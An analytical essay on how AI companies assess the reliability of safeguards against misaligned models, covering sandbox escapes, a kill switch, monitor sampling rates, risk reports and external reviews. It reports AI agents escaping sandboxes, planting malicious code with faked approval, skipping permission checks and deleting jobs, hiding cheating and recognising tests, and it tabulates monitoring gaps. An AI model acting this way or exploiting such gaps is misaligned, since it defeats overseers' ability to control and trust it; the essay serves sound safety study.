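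OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These tests could support an estimated failure rate, but copies of one model may try many of the same ideas, so repeated failures to escape would be weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. Any bound would also apply only to models no better at escaping than the ones that did the testing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends testing with versions of the model saved during training. This brings the testers closer in ability to the model being trained, but training continues after each version is saved, so the model may still become better at escaping than its testers.

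The third measure is a central system called Control Room, which can stop a job from getting any more output from a model within 35 seconds of receiving an order. That figure excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide to stop the job. In a September breach, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run then failed to stop automatically, which confused staff about whether it should stop, and they shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later.

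Control Room removes one cause of the delay, because it works even if the job ignores an order to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that it also refuses all requests if the system itself becomes unavailable. The relays at Kahl were fail-safe in a similar way, but they still stuck.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or responded to a false alarm. Such data would be fairly easy to collect. If staff used Control Room to stop 3,000 harmless jobs and every one stopped in time, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. Unlike a sandbox test result, this one would not automatically become obsolete with a new model, unless the model could interfere with Control Room.

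The monitors that trigger a stop are harder to assess. OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as the one in September would have come before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the July incident, so the replay only partly tested how the system would handle a new one. The September alert is better evidence because that incident was new, but one detection in one attempt is consistent with a monitor that misses up to 95% of breaches.

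Anthropic has added its own monitors, which block suspicious actions before they happen and alert a person. It also tested separate monitors that review transcripts afterwards, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same bad reasoning defeated both the model's caution and the check on it.

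OpenAI's last measure is to require an approved safety case for each research job in which a model works as an agent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls fully developed safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. A safety case could make the assumption behind a barrier's failure probability visible by stating how many independent escape attempts the barrier has survived and which model made them, though it does not by itself lower that probability. Nobody made this assumption visible for the sandboxes that failed in 2026.

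Better records would also help. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them. The Decoder reports that METR, which has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. If such a log also included failed escape attempts, developers could see whether each new model was getting closer to escaping before one succeeded.

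## AI companies' claims of low risk and their outside reviewers

After the sandbox escapes of July 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of a broader risk, that one of its models would contribute to a catastrophe by misbehaving on its own. It changed the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

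*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, attributes Anthropic's higher risk rating mainly to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In late July the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. A model acted against real targets in ten runs, or about 8% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it. Anthropic raised the rating before it had seen the transcripts, and said its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating.

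It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's risk estimate changed when its rating went from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the ratings have no strict definitions, and says he would have been inclined to choose "medium". If "very low" means 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" means 1 in 1,000, the estimate rose tenfold. But if the old estimate was already near the boundary between the two, it may hardly have moved.

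### How Anthropic's argument fits together

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers Mythos 5 as well as Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use. It lists eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, plant a backdoor in code for a later model to use, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic then considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each type,

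risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that nobody prevents

This resembles the accident formula, but Anthropic mostly fills it in with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which can't be multiplied the way numerical probabilities can.

Anthropic's most important claim is that its models can't hide their intentions well enough to misbehave for long without leaving evidence. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions.

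Anthropic also relies on alignment tests, in which researchers give a model opportunities to misbehave and watch what it does. It argues that a widespread fault would have shown up in these tests or during training, and that earlier models had no such fault. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may deliberately do badly in them.

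Alignment tests can also make models look worse than they are. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 complaint by the UK AI Security Institute that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers set out to make models resort to blackmail and kept trying until they did. The result shows that models can resort to blackmail but gives little idea of how often they would.

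The last part of the argument is monitoring. Anthropic expects that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitors would catch at least one of them in time.

All of this depends on the model being bad at hiding, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one did. Suppose alignment tests and monitoring would each miss a dangerous fault 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 1 time in 400. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is good at hiding, in which case each would miss the fault 80% of the time. The chance that both miss it is then about 1 in 66, mostly because of the 2% case. The model's skill at hiding would be a common cause of failure, like the shared level gauge on the fuel tank.

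The overall risk rating also cannot be lower than the rating for any one part of the risk. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately introduced misalignment as "low", so, as Mowshowitz notes, its overall rating could not have been "very low". NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they used 1 in 100,000 for both the whole Shuttle and its engines.

No one can confirm that eight routes are enough, either. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how the danger could also grow as bad aims spread while models are in use, for example through shared memory. It identifies Anthropic's report on Mythos as the only company report to discuss this explicitly.

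### What the monitors read

Anthropic uses other Claude models to monitor some of what its models do inside the company, and the blog post gives the share they read. The last column shows how many times a model would have to misbehave for a monitor that samples at random to have a 95% chance of reading at least one instance.

| Traffic inside Anthropic | Share read | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
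| Reasoning and answers from the most common agent software | All | 1 |
| Actions by common coding agents that could have a large effect | 25% | 11 |
| Other reasoning and answers with signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

Anthropic's argument that a model would eventually get caught is therefore strong for the first row of the table and weak for the last two. According to the blog post, all the incidents behind the higher rating happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%, but that can hardly be true of any incidents in the British institute's own tests.

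A monitor also has to detect problems in the text it processes, and its warnings have to reach a person. Anthropic uses a second stage to remove false alarms, and staff then read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. If it discards half of the real problems, the number of attempts needed roughly doubles.

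The sampling calculation is not valid if a model can choose where to misbehave. Anthropic says that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic described these only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. That is a good reason, but outsiders cannot examine this information, just as they cannot examine the US Navy's secret reactor records. Anthropic also asked its models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, and they did not identify them. This is mildly reassuring, though a model that planned to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

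Anthropic did not log or check some AI activity, including one employee's use of an agent for an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm it.

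In a longer failure, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 people who worked for outside companies giving feedback on the models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the fault went unnoticed. In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic rated the related risk "very low", a rating that assumed protection that was partly missing. It has since changed the rating to "low". Anthropic also searched the stored transcripts. The search flagged 62 exchanges, excluding the company's own testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse.

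Claude's attacks during hacking tests were discovered late, which also counts against the argument from monitoring. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the attacks.

### METR's agreement and its doubts

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments since the 2025 pilot, with access to text that the public versions leave out. For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read a February version and a revised version it received in March. METR disagreed with Anthropic more openly in May, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was "very low".

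A later METR review was more favourable to Anthropic's conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's method but affirmed that the risk is low.

Agreement about current models may not carry over to later ones, because Anthropic's argument depends mainly on what its models cannot do. The company can keep a good monitor for its next model, but every improvement in the model weakens an argument based on limited capability. If limited capability has kept the risk low, the absence of a catastrophe so far is also little evidence that the safeguards work.

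Doubts about the method also limit how much anyone can learn from the result. Suppose an assessment gives a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 84% sure after seeing a "low" result.

METR is more independent than a paid consultant, but not completely independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its reviews, but that AI companies give it free access to their models. In a separate assessment in November, Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about its detailed estimates.

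Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's scaling policy. The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out. METR has also tried assessing risk itself instead of reviewing a company's assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

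### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

Google DeepMind made a narrower argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not share. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people oversee it. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks meant to represent these abilities and concluded that the model did not have enough of them.

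The premise that severe harm requires both abilities matters much more to the argument than the second set of tests. If the premise is true, lacking either ability is enough to prevent severe harm, so the argument fails only if both test results are wrong. With 10% doubt about each result and independent errors, the chance of that is 1%. If there is also a 10% doubt about the premise, the chance that the argument fails is almost 11%.

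In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) focused on such weaknesses. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. One was Robin Bloomfield, who had studied how confident experts are in safety systems long before AI companies wrote safety cases. The reviewers first read DeepMind's argument separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its logic, looked for ways Gemini could cause harm, weighed the test results and wrote three opposing arguments. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was unsafe.

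DeepMind had supported its premise by arguing that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers answered with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

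They had to choose a threshold because DeepMind had not set one and had said elsewhere that this was for society to decide. They chose $1 billion of losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

DeepMind also did not specify whether its claim covered only the model or included its tools, memory and filters. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. DeepMind set no numerical target for the risk, so nobody can say how good the test results needed to be. It listed several objections to its own argument, but did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

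Barrett and colleagues judged the results to be moderately good evidence that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and the tests of situational awareness were narrow.

The argument also had no clear expiry rule. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that expectation to anything measurable. The argument relied on the model lacking the ability to plan ahead and understand its situation, yet DeepMind was working to increase these abilities because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which test results, new tools or changes of use would invalidate the argument.

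Anthropic has something closer to an expiry rule for its assessment of the risk from automated research. Mowshowitz describes CoBench, a test of how many past problems at Anthropic a model can trace to their cause. Anthropic thinks a model that scores 85% could fully replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, so two more improvements of that size would pass the threshold. Anthropic set the threshold by judgement, but anyone can see when a model reaches it.

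DeepMind had little part in the review. It explained its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on Gemini's deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision, though some of the omissions would be normal in a research paper. They also praised DeepMind for being more open than most companies about its argument and the argument's weaknesses.

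### What a cheating rate measures

Testers can also measure directly how often a model misbehaves. Suppose they run two AI agents through 25 scenarios, and one cheats in 2% of runs and the other in 50%. If each agent does a million similar tasks and a monitor misses 1% of the cheating, it will miss 200 cases by the first agent and 5,000 by the second.

For a monitor or a sandbox, a cheating rate is a demand frequency, meaning how often the safeguard has to work. The testers would have to measure the monitor's 1% failure rate separately. For the training that is supposed to make a model honest, the cheating rate is a failure probability, but only in these scenarios.

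As with repeated software tests, more runs of the same 25 scenarios would add little evidence about any others.

The rate can also change when a model recognises the test. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The model often cheated on impossible programming tasks, but much less when researchers presented the tasks as a test for cheating. When they told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. A low rate of cheating could therefore come from an honest model or from one that recognised the test.

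Cheating rates are most useful for comparing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to expect a new one to be safe. Running old and new models through the same scenarios would help show whether they are similar enough to support that inference. If the new model cheated much more often, its predecessor's record would be a poor guide to its safety. Cheating on a task is also very different from causing a catastrophe, so even a precise cheating rate could not replace the rest of the safety argument.

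### Whether to state a number

Barrett and colleagues expect a high-stakes safety case to state its target and the remaining risk, as safety cases in other industries do. An author who gives a number has to say what it covers and over what period. Critics can then change one input and see how much the result moves, as the NRC and EPRI did when they argued about how many tests to count. Later events can also contradict a number, but nothing short of a catastrophe would clearly contradict a claim of "low" risk, and even a catastrophe might only have been bad luck.

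The opposing argument is that nobody has the data, so a number would only make a guess look like a measurement. The same reviewers declined to give point estimates when they weighed DeepMind's test results, saying that the probabilities were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's formula as true by definition but does not know how anyone could add up the harm it describes. If experienced reviewers could not assign these probabilities after three months, a company under pressure to release a model is unlikely to do better, and it has a reason to prefer a small number.

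Some safety cases avoid the problem by comparing the model with an older system that people already use. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have certified the older system as safe. Anthropic estimates both the total risk from its models and the risk they add in a world where other companies have similar ones. The added risk can be small for every company even when the total risk is large.

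The objection to false precision is convincing for the probability of catastrophe, but much less so for the reliability of safeguards. A company can work backwards from the risk it will tolerate to the reliability it needs, as Littlewood and Povyakalo suggested for software. If it will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, its safeguards must prevent catastrophe in at least 99% of the cases where the model is misaligned. The 1% chance of misalignment is still a guess, but readers can substitute their own estimate and ask whether the monitors have come anywhere near the reliability it requires.

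Staff could partly measure that reliability by planting harmful actions in ordinary traffic and counting how many reach a person. If they planted 1,000 in the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%, they should expect the monitor to process about two.
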